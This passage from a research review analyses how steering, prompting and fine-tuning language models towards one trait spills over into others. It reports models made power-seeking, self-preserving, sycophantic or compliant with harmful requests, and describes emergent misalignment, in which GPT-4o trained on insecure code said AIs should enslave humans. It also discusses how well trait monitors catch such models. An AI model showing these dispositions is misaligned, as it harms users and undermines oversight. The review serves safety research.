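The opposite mismatch, large spillover between vectors that hardly overlap, appears in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026). Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, acting as an agent that carries out tasks by calling tools, towards autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking ("risk calibration") and deference.

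Yap extracted each vector in three steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts, one calling for a high level of the trait and the other for a low level, and rewrite the activations as features with a sparse autoencoder.
2. Train a linear probe to tell the high prompts from the low ones by their features.
3. Convert the probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream.

The agent then worked through 50 scenarios under 36 conditions, for 1,800 runs. It could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were questions to the user.

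Yap measured how each vector affected all five traits by counting tool calls and turns instead of using a judge model. The table gives each change as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the spread of the results. Effects on a vector's own trait are in bold.

| Trait measured | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk-taking vector | Deference vector |
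|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | **0.94** | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | **0.62** | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | **−0.52** | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk-taking | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | **0.40** | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | **−0.52** |

All five of Yap's vectors raised autonomy and lowered deference, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) measures side effects as the average absolute movement of the other traits per unit of movement in the target trait. By that measure, Yap's vectors range from 0.76 for tool use to 2.1 for risk-taking. Yap concludes that all five mainly change one disposition, whether the model acts independently or defers to the user.

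The vectors hardly overlap. The largest cosine between any two was 0.086, which is about four times the typical value for random directions in this model's 2,048 dimensions but far too small to explain the effects in the table.

Some of the apparent spillover comes from how the traits are scored. The autonomy score is 1 if the agent asks the user nothing and 0 otherwise, and the deference score is the reverse, so those two rows contain the same information. An agent that does nothing also counts as fully autonomous, and this happened often. At the strength used in the table, the tool-use vector left the agent making no tool calls in 58 per cent of scenarios, against 38 per cent without steering. At higher strengths of the persistence and risk-taking vectors, the agent asked fewer questions but did not take other actions instead, so the large effects of these vectors on autonomy may mostly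 reflect an agent that had stopped working.

The deference vector also made the agent less deferential, and the persistence vector made it less persistent. So almost any strong push might disrupt the model's habit of asking the user. A comparison with random vectors of equal length would test this, but Yap doesn't report one.

The evidence is better for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, because all three significantly increased the number of tool calls other than questions. However, in one successful condition for each vector, code execution made up 48 per cent of calls with the autonomy vector, web searches made up 88 per cent with the tool-use vector, and the mix was more even with the deference vector. All three vectors seem to make the agent more likely to act, but lead it to take different actions.

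### Shared behaviour and shared directions

Yap infers that the agency axis is not a single direction in activation space, and that steering in several distinct directions produces the same behaviour. A table of behaviour like this one does not prove that there is a shared axis in the activations, though small cosines do not rule one out.

Suppose five unit vectors are perpendicular to one another. Each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $u$, the unit vector along their average. If the choice between asking and acting responds only to $u$, every vector will change it by the same amount. But the spillover formula predicts no spillover, because the overlap between any two vectors is zero. The shared part of that overlap is $0.45 \times 0.45 = 0.20$, and the remainders contribute −0.20. PCA wouldn't pick out $u$ either, because each of the five components would explain 20 per cent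 of the variance.

Shared behaviour can also arise later in the model. Yap added the autonomy vector at layer 22, the tool use and risk-taking vectors at layer 21, the deference vector at layer 15 and the persistence vector at layer 23. Different layers may represent the same information with different directions, so, as Yap acknowledges, cosines between these vectors are hard to interpret. Even vectors that are perpendicular at one layer could produce similar activations at a later one. To test this, a researcher could add each vector at its own layer and compare the changes at a single later layer. If those changes point the same way, the vectors' effects share a direction only later in the model.

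The comparison between tool use and risk-taking avoids the problem of different layers. The cosine between their vectors was −0.065, so the formula predicts that each vector will slightly lower the other trait's score. Instead, the tool-use vector raised the risk-taking score by 0.45, and the risk-taking vector raised the tool-use score by 0.26, although the second increase was not statistically significant.

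The extraction method may also have made the vectors look more distinct than the traits are. Two probes can detect the same information with very different weights, as the preference probes in Gilg and colleagues' study did. Frising and Balcells also found their directions by regression, fitting Big Five scores for 406 fictional characters, and those directions were nearly perpendicular too. But Feng and colleagues, who subtracted averages, found several large cosines. The studies used different models, so the method isn't the only possible reason for the difference. Yap lists the lack of a comparison with averaged vectors as a limitation.

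Another result fits the idea that many vectors can affect a single decision. Adding the autonomy vector while the model was reading the prompt had a detectable effect, but adding it only while the model was writing did not. Yap suggests that the model decides whether to ask or act before it starts writing. If so, vectors with little in common could all affect that early decision. But this test covered only the autonomy vector, and all the results come from one model with an unusual architecture, so the agency axis may not appear in other models.

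If traits share an axis in the model's behaviour but their vectors don't share directions, a few numbers per trait may still summarise the table of side effects. Researchers would have to estimate those numbers by steering the model and measuring what it does, because they couldn't calculate them from the trait vectors in advance.

### Steering towards two traits at once

A July 2026 audit by Zeng and colleagues covers far more pairs, but it tests steering towards two traits at once. The team steered Qwen3-8B towards every pair of 19 traits, including sycophancy, sarcasm, anger and the Big Five. They added both vectors at layer 20, each at the highest strength they had used for single traits, and compared the scores with those from steering towards one trait alone.

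A pair of traits counts as constructive if both score at least 50 and neither drops by more than 20 points. It counts as dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other drops by more than 20 points, and as destructive if both drop by more than 20 points.

| Outcome | Pairs | Mean cosine between the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 64 | 0.13 |
| Dominant | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive | 40 | 0.24 |

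The destructive pairs, which include angry with evil and evil with sarcastic, had the highest mean cosine. The spillover formula predicts instead that traits with similar vectors will reinforce each other, because each vector raises the reading for the other trait.

Excessive steering may explain part of this. Adding two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.24, each at strength 2.5, is equivalent to using a single vector of that length at strength 3.9. At the dominant pairs' mean cosine of −0.02, the equivalent strength is 3.5. Both are well above the 2.5 used for one trait, and Bas and Novak found that trait scores fall once steering becomes too strong. But the difference between 3.9 and 3.5 is small, so excessive strength probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The team didn't use random vectors of matching length, which would have helped separate the effect of excessive strength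 from a conflict between particular traits.

How strongly the model already showed a trait was a better guide to destructive outcomes than cosine similarity. All 40 destructive outcomes occurred among the 120 pairs in which both traits were "steerable" (weak by default), and none among the 51 pairs with at least one "natural" trait (already strong in the model), such as conscientiousness. Zeng and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is "useful but insufficient".

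Vectors may combine more predictably at lower strengths. Feng and colleagues added their inventive and nervous vectors, both at strength 1, and measured carelessness, which had a baseline score of 2.8. The inventive vector alone raised the score by 0.7, and the nervous vector alone raised it by 7.7. With both vectors, the score was 11.2, exactly the baseline plus the two separate increases. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* similarly reports that the target trait's score tends to rise almost in proportion to steering strength, up to the most effective strength. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that simply adding several personality vectors often causes interference, because one vector's shift changes the activations on which the next one acts.

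These pair experiments test whether two edits combine. They can't replace a table of spillovers, for which Zeng and colleagues would have had to steer towards each trait alone and score the other 18.

### Comparing all the cosines with all the side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering towards each of a set of behaviours changes the others, then tests whether the cosines between the steering vectors predict these changes. The test uses held-out $R^2$, the share of variation in the changes that the cosines explain for pairs left out when fitting the prediction. Zero means that the cosines do no better than guessing the average.

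In the control table, which allowed a separate layer for each behaviour, $R^2$ was about −0.02, no better than after shuffling the labels. Significant side effects occurred at every level of similarity, which agrees with Yap's finding that vectors with tiny cosines can have large side effects. The result may also share a weakness with Yap's, because cosines between vectors from different layers mean little.

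The cosines did better on behaviour sets that passed the study's validation checks. After whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary about equally in every direction, $R^2$ reached 0.20 to 0.21 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.16 to 0.17 in Qwen2.5-7B. The study could reliably detect values above about 0.04, so these results are unlikely to be noise. An $R^2$ of 0.20 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. That is strong enough to help decide which side effects to check first, but too weak to replace measuring them. In Qwen2.5-7B, unwhitened cosines reached an $R^2$ of 0.298 among the pairs with significant side effects, but researchers can identify those pairs only after running the experiment.

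Whitening reduces the influence of the directions along which activations vary most. Those directions can dominate raw cosines without having much effect on behaviour. When Frising and Balcells steered Llama along the direction of greatest variance in its activations, its answers about extraversion didn't reliably change. A shared axis that explains a large share of the variance among trait vectors may therefore account for a smaller share of the side effects.

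The study also grouped the behaviours twice, first by the similarity of their vectors and then by their side effects. The adjusted Rand index for the two groupings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.064 in Gemma-3-4B, −0.053 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.198 in Qwen2.5-7B. Behaviours with similar vectors therefore didn't generally have similar side effects.

Forecasts of side effects may not transfer between models, even when the models' trait vectors have similar geometry. *Persona Non Grata* compared the pattern of cosines among Big Five vectors in four models and found correlations of 0.898 to 0.986 between models. If cosines were enough to determine side effects, a forecast that worked in one of these models should work almost as well in the others. But in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the best similarity measure for each validated set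 relied on something specific to that model.

The cosine between two trait vectors combines their overlap along the shared axes with the overlap between their remainders, the parts of the vectors outside those axes. An $R^2$ for cosines therefore can't show which overlap predicts the side effects. A researcher could separate the two by computing the axes from other traits, then using the products of the traits' loadings and the overlap of their remainders as separate predictors. If the loading products alone predicted held-out side effects as well as the full cosines did, the shared axes would account for whatever the cosines can predict.

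## Spillover from prompting and fine-tuning across many traits

When researchers steer a model, they know exactly which vector they have added, but the cosines between vectors still explained at most about a fifth of the side effects. With prompting and fine-tuning, they don't know in advance which way the edit will move the model, but they can measure the side effects of many edits and check whether the table of results has the pattern that a few shared axes would produce. Hunter and colleagues did this for 24 traits in three models.

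### Ten tables of side effects

The traits include prosocial ones such as agreeableness and cooperation, antisocial ones such as spitefulness and narcissism, some that mainly concern AI, such as claiming to be sentient, and a few styles of reasoning. The models are Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The team raised each trait in up to four ways:

- a system prompt that asks for the trait;
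- few-shot prompting, with eight example answers that show it;
- supervised fine-tuning of a rank-32 adapter on 50 such answers, which for the Qwen models meant a single pass in batches of eight, or about seven updates;
- reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and training favours the ones that a judge model scores higher for the trait.

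The team did not use system prompts with the base model or few-shot prompts with Nemotron, which left ten combinations of model and method. For each combination, they edited each of the 24 traits once and scored the result on all 24, making 240 edits in total.

The team dropped 24 of these edits because the target trait rose by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Among these failures, supervised fine-tuning did not make Qwen3.5-9B more agreeable, more caring about users or animals, more honest and humble, or more neurotic. A chatbot probably shows the first four traits already, so it has little room to show more of them. Dropping the failed edits leaves the table with few edits towards kindness, which affects any average over it.

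### From a judge's scores to a spillover

A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, judges every answer in two steps. It first rates whether the answer gives any evidence about the trait, and the team discards answers that score below 50 out of 100. It then gives each remaining answer a score $s$ from 0 to 100 for the trait itself. The model's overall score for trait B is

$$z_B = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \log\frac{s_p + 0.5}{100.5 - s_p},$$

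where $n$ is the number of test questions (at least 100 per trait) and $\sigma_B$ is the spread of the single-answer values across the original model and all its edited versions. The extra half point keeps the logarithm finite at 0 and 100. Because of the division by $\sigma_B$, a spillover of 1 means that the average answer moved by one standard deviation.

The logit magnifies small changes near the ends of the scale, so some large spillovers may come from a model that went from never showing a trait to showing it slightly.

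The team's filter to remove questions that bring out several traits also has limits. Each question came with two example answers, one high in the trait and one low in it. The filter removed a question only if its two answers also differed too much on more than one other trait, so a question that overlaps with just one other trait can pass. Some overlap is unavoidable for pairs such as power-seeking and self-preservation.

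The first judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with those of a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, when all traits were pooled. Within single traits the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.95, so some columns of the tables are noisier than the pooled figure suggests. The team compared the scores with human judgment only in spot checks.

### Three factors behind half the variation

In the median edit, the other traits moved on average 27 per cent as far as the target trait. This figure stayed between 20 and 31 per cent for every method and type of model. If all traits were equally responsive to edits and nothing else moved them, it would correspond to a typical cosine of about 0.27 between two trait directions, which is plausible given the overlaps in the published lists of trait vectors.

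To look for common causes, Hunter and colleagues kept the 19 traits that have counterparts in human psychology, subtracted each method's average row, and applied exploratory factor analysis. Unlike PCA, factor analysis describes each trait as a weighted sum of a few common factors plus a part of its own. Three factors explained about half of the variance:

| Factor | Traits with the largest loadings |
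|---|---|
| 1 | narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| 2 | agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68), caring about animals (0.59) |
| 3 | honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

Factors 2 and 3 look like friendliness and morality, the two halves of warmth in Koch and colleagues' scheme. No competence factor appears, but the list contains hardly any traits that could form one. The software also rotated the factors so that each trait would load mainly on one. As with the plane of warmth and competence, a different rotation would fit the data equally well and suggest different names.

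The estimate that the factors explain about half of the spillover may be too low, because the tables seem to include the on-target scores. These scores are about four times as large as the spillovers and are specific to one trait by design. Each trait is the target in only about one row in twenty, but its on-target scores could account for a third of its variance. Without them, the factors might explain well over half.

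All three factors recur in all three models. The team compared each model's loadings with the average of the other two using Tucker's congruence, the cosine between two lists of loadings. Every value was at least 0.92, while the 95th percentile for shuffled data was 0.58. Drift can't explain this agreement, because the team had subtracted the average rows. The result fits the prediction that a few numbers per trait should reproduce much of the table.

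A halo effect in the judge probably doesn't explain the whole pattern either, since a judge that simply liked some answers better would produce one factor rather than three. The example answers are harder to rule out as a cause. All three models learned from the same 50 answers per trait, mostly written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so any traits the writer habitually expresses together would appear together in every model. The reinforcement-learning runs avoid this problem because they use no written examples, but the team pooled them with the other runs.

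### Is spillover the same in both directions?

Hunter and colleagues tested the predicted symmetry by using the spillover from B to A to forecast the spillover from A to B. The rank correlation, which compares the order of values rather than their sizes, was 0.56 for reinforcement learning but only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning.

Spillover between two traits can be stronger in one direction than the other. Fine-tuning a model to be spiteful raised its compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, its punitiveness by 0.65 and its power-seeking by 0.43. Fine-tuning it to seek power raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and training for narcissism or for acquiring resources did not raise it. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged (−0.08). Both patterns would be expected if examples of one trait also display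 the other, but not the reverse.

Unequal edits could explain some of this. In the spillover formula, with $\alpha_A$ for the strength of the edit to A and $g_A$ for how readily A's score responds,

$$\frac{S(A \to B)}{S(B \to A)} = \frac{\alpha_A\, g_B}{\alpha_B\, g_A}.$$

A strong edit or a responsive score can make spillover much larger in one direction than in the other. But all four quantities on the right are positive, so the two spillovers must have the same sign. Counting how often their signs match would be a fairer test of the geometry than correlating their sizes, and the published tables contain all the data needed.

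Drift also reduces symmetry, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't explain a symmetry correlation as low as 0.18. Drift's predictions correlate with fine-tuning spillover at 0.58, so drift explains about a third of the variance. Chance differences between runs can account for at most another third, because two models with the same edits correlate at 0.69 on average. That leaves at least a third that is reproducible and depends on both traits. If all of it were symmetric, the symmetry correlation would be at least 0.35.

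A natural explanation for the difference is that the two training methods use different answers. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives and makes those with a high score for A more likely. This is close to what the covariance formula for persona selection describes, and the covariance of A with B equals that of B with A. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers that another model wrote, so it also picks up whatever else those answers contain.

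The 0.56 could still reflect a halo effect rather than shared axes. In these runs the same judge rewarded the answers and scored the results, and a halo effect in its ratings could also produce symmetric spillover.

### What predicts the side effects of fine-tuning

The geometric account also implies that the profile of side effects should not depend on how one raises a trait. A system prompt, a reward and a set of examples that all make a model more narcissistic would move it along much the same direction, and only the distance would differ. The team compared several ways to forecast the side effects of supervised fine-tuning:

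| Forecast based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait in the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift (the average over all other edits to the model) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best conditions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples without a target trait | 0.34 |
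| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | about 0.24 |
| Symmetry | 0.18 |

Spillover clearly depends on the method. Profiles are more similar between two models fine-tuned on the same data than between two training methods used on one model. The effect of method is even clearer with few-shot prompting, which predicted fine-tuning spillover at 0.67 in the base Qwen model but at only 0.16 in the chat version. This may be because eight examples don't change a chat model much; a quarter of those edits failed outright. Hunter and colleagues treat the dependence on method as evidence against the strong form of the Persona Selection Model, in which each edit only selects a character. The shared-axis account could accommodate it if each method shifts a model along the same axes in different proportions, but researchers would then have to measure loadings separately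 for each method.

These figures are not corrected for drift, the average change in each trait across all edits. If most edits make a model less caring, any two tables will show a decline in caring, even if they differ on the effects of particular edits. This may partly explain both the 0.71 between models and the 0.58 for system prompts. Subtracting each column's average before comparing the tables would show how much agreement remains about the effects of particular edits.

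Claude did no better with the geometric assumption than with its own intuition. All the theories it received gave correlations between 0.21 and 0.35, and none was clearly best.

The forecast from human psychology is itself a model with a few shared axes. Claude read a summary of research on human personality and gave each trait loadings on six factors, including agreeableness, neuroticism and a "dark" factor of low honesty and humility. The predicted spillover between two traits was proportional to the cosine between their loadings, and was reduced for traits that have no good human counterpart. The forecast used no activations or test results, so its correlation of 0.32 with the measured spillover is some support for axes of this kind. The correlation was 0.41 for the pairs of traits that are most strongly correlated in humans.

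The team describes the correlation of 0.32 as roughly half of the predictable signal, because the models correlate with one another at only 0.69. The share is smaller in terms of variance, about 10 per cent against 48 per cent. Some of the largest effects also lie outside the six factors. Training a model to sound certain lowered its agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations, although the forecast change was about zero. A chatbot that stops hedging may also stop softening what it tells the user, even though people can be both confident and pleasant.

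In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) found a closer parallel with humans. They fine-tuned language models on as few as 36 questionnaire items about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and the models' behaviour on other tests shifted to closely resemble that of people high in these traits. The two results are compatible, because a dark persona can carry over to new situations as a whole even if its separate traits do not raise one another equally, as with spitefulness.

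### Where drift comes from

Drift predicts fine-tuning spillover as well as a system prompt for the right trait does, although it contains no information about which trait the edit targeted. Shared axes seem at first to have no part in it. But averaging the spillover formula over many targets gives

$$\text{drift}_B \approx \alpha\, g_B\,(\bar v \cdot v_B),$$

where $\bar v$ is the average vector of the edited traits. If the list of traits leans to one side of a shared axis, $\bar v$ does too, and every trait on that axis will drift.

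The 19 traits that supervised fine-tuning managed to raise in Qwen3.5-9B are mostly antisocial. Seven belong to the first factor, which includes narcissism and power-seeking, and four more are spitefulness, punitiveness, self-preservation and compliance with harmful requests. Only three (cooperation, rule-based ethics and virtue ethics) are clearly prosocial, because the edits towards agreeableness and caring failed. On average, these edits would therefore make the model less caring even if the fine-tuning process itself had no effect.

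To separate the two, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each model on datasets of the same form that were meant to teach no trait in particular. The changes in Qwen3.5-9B, in standard deviations, were:

| Trait | Drift | No target trait |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

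Fine-tuning on neutral examples shifted these traits in the same direction as targeted fine-tuning, but only a fifth to a third as far. Across all traits and models, the shifts from neutral and targeted fine-tuning correlated at 0.46, so some of the drift comes from fine-tuning itself. The rest may come from what the targeted edits have in common, but neutral answers may also be closer to what the model would have written anyway, and so change it less.

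Drift can make an edit's effects look more surprising than they are. Training for cooperation lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each, averaged over the three models, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. The forecast from human psychology was that all three would move the other way. But an average edit to Qwen3.5-9B also makes the model less caring and more compliant, and it lowers caring by almost twice as much. Training for cooperation may therefore have protected the model's concern for the user, relative to other edits.

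### Drift and likeness to the assistant

In Qwen3.5-9B, trait scores drift towards those of the base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlates at 0.88 with the difference between the base model's scores and the chat model's. Some of this could be regression to the middle of the scale, since chat models' scores are often extreme, but the correlation is still 0.72 after adjusting for starting scores. Hunter and colleagues suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes part of the character the model acquired in assistant training.

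This seems to be movement away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, because a model that claims to be sentient and cares less about the user has become less like a default assistant. *The Assistant Axis* also found that a base model already represents much the same direction, so fine-tuning would not have to create a new one.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base also produced activation shifts with a large common direction, which makes a single explanation less likely because a base model has no assistant training to undo. If anything, training it on 50 tidy answers to questions should make it more like an assistant. The common shift in base models and the drift in chat models could be opposite movements along one axis, or they could be unrelated.

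*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* found that how far fine-tuning moved a model away from the assistant end depended heavily on the training data, so fine-tuning does not automatically cause this shift.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a contrasting case. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through training data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers from a model that favours owls. As a control, the team fine-tuned models on data from a model with no favourite animal and tracked the probability of naming each animal. Some probabilities rose, others fell, and a few spiked and then returned. Animals with higher initial probabilities fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in the two versions of the experiment. Neutral fine-tuning can thus change preferences without shifting them in a consistent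 direction. Drift towards the base model may be confined to traits that assistant training had shaped strongly.

A direct test of whether movement along the Assistant Axis causes the drift in behaviour would need only activations that Hunter and colleagues already know how to collect. The first step would be to compute the axis for Qwen3.5-9B and measure its cosine similarity with the average shift from fine-tuning without a target trait. A high similarity would not be enough, since the model could move along the axis as a by-product of whatever causes the drift. The second step would therefore be to hold the model's position on the axis fixed and see whether the drift disappears.

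### Training towards the opposite trait

Reversing an edit should reverse the spillover that comes from shared axes but leave drift unchanged. Averaging over training in both directions also balances the list of traits, leaving only the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Hunter and colleagues also trained seven of the traits down, but only with supervised fine-tuning. They don't report how much of each side effect changed sign, but their test of the human-psychology forecast is indirect evidence. The forecast assumes that training a trait down has exactly the opposite side effects to training it up. Its predictions correlated with the results at 0.33 over the 1,426 spillovers from training traits up, and at 0.32 when including the 483 spillovers from training traits down. If the predictions for training down had been uncorrelated with the results, the pooled correlation would have dropped to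 about 0.25. They must therefore have correlated at roughly 0.3, nearly as well as the predictions for training up.

The part of the spillover that follows human trait correlations therefore seems to reverse when the edit does, as it would if it came from shared axes. The calculation can't show whether the much larger part that the forecast misses also reverses.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) trained two low-rank adapters for each Big Five trait, one to amplify it and one to suppress it, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose behaviour it measured most fully, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait most but also changed some of the others. Combining two adapters produced roughly the sum of their separate effects.

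Subtracting an adapter from the weights also reversed its side effects, at least in one case. Gemma 3 27B tends to express frustration when it can't solve a puzzle. Adding the adapter that amplifies neuroticism made this worse, and subtracting that adapter reduced it about as much as adding the one that suppresses neuroticism.

In the weights, the amplifier and suppressor for each of the five traits pointed in opposing directions, with a negative cosine. The activation shifts in Qwen3-8B-Base did not oppose each other, even for traits that behaved as opposites. The training data could explain the difference. Each adapter in *Persona Cartography* learned from pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid, both written by the same teacher model. The adapter therefore didn't learn features the two answers shared, such as the teacher's style. The subtraction used to make a trait vector is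 useful because it cancels shared features in the same way. When the rejected answers came from the model itself instead of the teacher, amplifiers and suppressors no longer lay on opposite sides of the original model.

Even so, some drift remained. As a control, the team trained an adapter on instructions not to vary in any of the five traits. This adapter still changed how often Llama apologised for mistakes it had not made, by almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed the agreeableness adapter's whole effect to agreeableness.

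### Do the behavioural factors exist in the activations?

Yap's experiment with agentic traits suggested that a factor in a table of scores may not correspond to any direction inside the model. Hunter and colleagues looked for their factors in the activation shifts of the 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. An earlier version of their test had produced six behavioural factors, and only one of them, empathy, appeared as an axis of variation among the shifts more clearly than expected by chance. Grouping the shifts by similarity gave five clusters that only partly matched the behavioural ones.

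This is the study's most direct evidence against the shared-axis account of fine-tuning, but it has limits. The team measured the shifts on 50 neutral prompts. A model can learn to be spiteful towards someone who has wronged the user and still process a neutral question much as before, so the measured shifts may not reflect the changes that the behavioural tests detect. Comparing activations on the test questions would be more informative. The model and the list of traits also differed from those in the main experiment.

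Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did find a dominant axis, using a different design, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted vectors for seven safety-relevant traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, three with harmful or insecure answers and one with ordinary mathematics problems, and measured how far each model's average activation moved along each vector. Over 48 runs, one axis explained 78.6 per cent of the variance in these shifts. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking and confidence.

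Part of this pattern arises because the seven vectors overlap, so readings for honesty and harmlessness tend to move together whatever the model does. The team simulated shifts of the same size in random directions, and at the 95th percentile these put about 54 per cent of the variance on one axis. The observed share is 24 points higher. When the team corrected the readings for the overlap, the leading axis still explained 67 to 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. The axis therefore reflects both the similarity of the traits and something about how fine-tuning shifts these models.

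A shift along the shared axis may reflect drift more than a change of character. Training on mathematics moved Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but by a different distance. Each shift had a cosine of about 0.98 with the axis. In the Mistral and Qwen models, the shifts from mathematics training aligned less closely with the axis.

The movement can be a poor guide to behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each model on reckless advice about extreme sports and another on sensible answers to the same questions. The sensible answers moved Llama 72 per cent as far as the reckless ones did, and Qwen 65 per cent. Yet across the four models, the versions trained on sensible answers gave harmful answers to unrelated questions less than half a per cent of the time, compared with 7 to 26 per cent for the versions trained on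 reckless advice.

The rest of the trait profile contains information that the shared axis lacks. Two versions of Llama had moved almost equally far along the axis, but their readings on individual traits differed, and one gave 4.0 per cent harmful answers while the other gave 29.2 per cent. Detection from the leading axis alone missed 18.9 per cent of harmful versions, while detection from all seven readings missed 1.8 per cent. A single "evil" vector, built as in the persona-vector work, detected most harmful versions but also flagged a quarter of the harmless ones. In these models, fine-tuning raises the evil reading along with other readings, and the evil reading alone doesn't show whether a model will behave harmfully.

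## Narrow harmful training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is an extreme form of spillover, in which training a model to do one harmful thing makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no comment on the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. It said, for example, that AIs should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideology. The original model never gave such answers. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

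Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it, as the Persona Selection Model predicts. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent the examples convey matters more than the code itself. They also found the effect in a base model, so it doesn't require earlier training as an assistant.

The size of the effect varies a lot. On a broader set of 48 questions, GPT-4o's rate was only 6 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove a model's misalignment almost at once, largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. Most experiments on open models therefore use three datasets that produce the effect more strongly: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and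 reckless advice about extreme sports. In these experiments, an answer counts as misaligned only if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

According to the shared-axis account, reckless financial advice and praise for dictators share a component, and training a model on the first moves it along that component. Several teams have tested this by removing or adding such a component.

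### A subspace that exists before the harmful training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the common component in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The method resembles the usual recipe for a trait vector, except that the model reads the same answer twice:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It reads this answer behind a system prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and harmful, and again behind one that describes the speaker as cautious and helpful.
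3. The researcher averages the activations over the answer in each reading and subtracts the second average from the first.

The difference between the two readings comes from the system prompt's description of the speaker. Both readings contain the same answer, so rudeness or any other feature of its wording can't explain the difference.

Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of prompts in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four leading directions for each domain. The resulting subspaces overlap considerably, with an average squared cosine of 0.513, where 1 means that two subspaces coincide and 0 that they are perpendicular. Random subspaces would give about 0.0008.

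That baseline is isotropic, so it is easy to exceed. Subspaces for writing style, built from contrasts such as formal and casual, overlapped even more across the four domains, at 0.801, so a large overlap is not specific to character. But the persona subspace captures more than style, because the combined persona subspace and the combined style subspace overlapped by only 0.182.

### Removing the subspace and adding it

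For the main experiment, Nadaf computed a separate persona subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three middle layers. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the program replaced every activation $h$ at those layers with

$$h - QQ^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The model could then learn from the advice only through the other 5,116 or so dimensions. Nadaf switched the removal off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned.

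| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona subspace from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Remove a random subspace of equal rank during training | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Remove the persona subspace from activations after training | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| Remove the persona subspace from weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Keep only the persona subspace in weight gradients | 11.5% | 26.7% |

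Removing the subspace during training prevented broad misalignment, with no misaligned answers among 2,100. Removing it had the same effect when Nadaf trained a model on extreme-sports advice.

However, the intervention also prevented the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The share of reckless answers to financial questions fell from 90 per cent to zero. A test of shared axes should hold the effect on the target trait constant, which this one did not. The result shows that reckless financial advice and broad misbehaviour both depend on the subspace during training, but it doesn't show that one can block the spillover and keep the target behaviour. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have taken away the model's capacity to represent any bad character.

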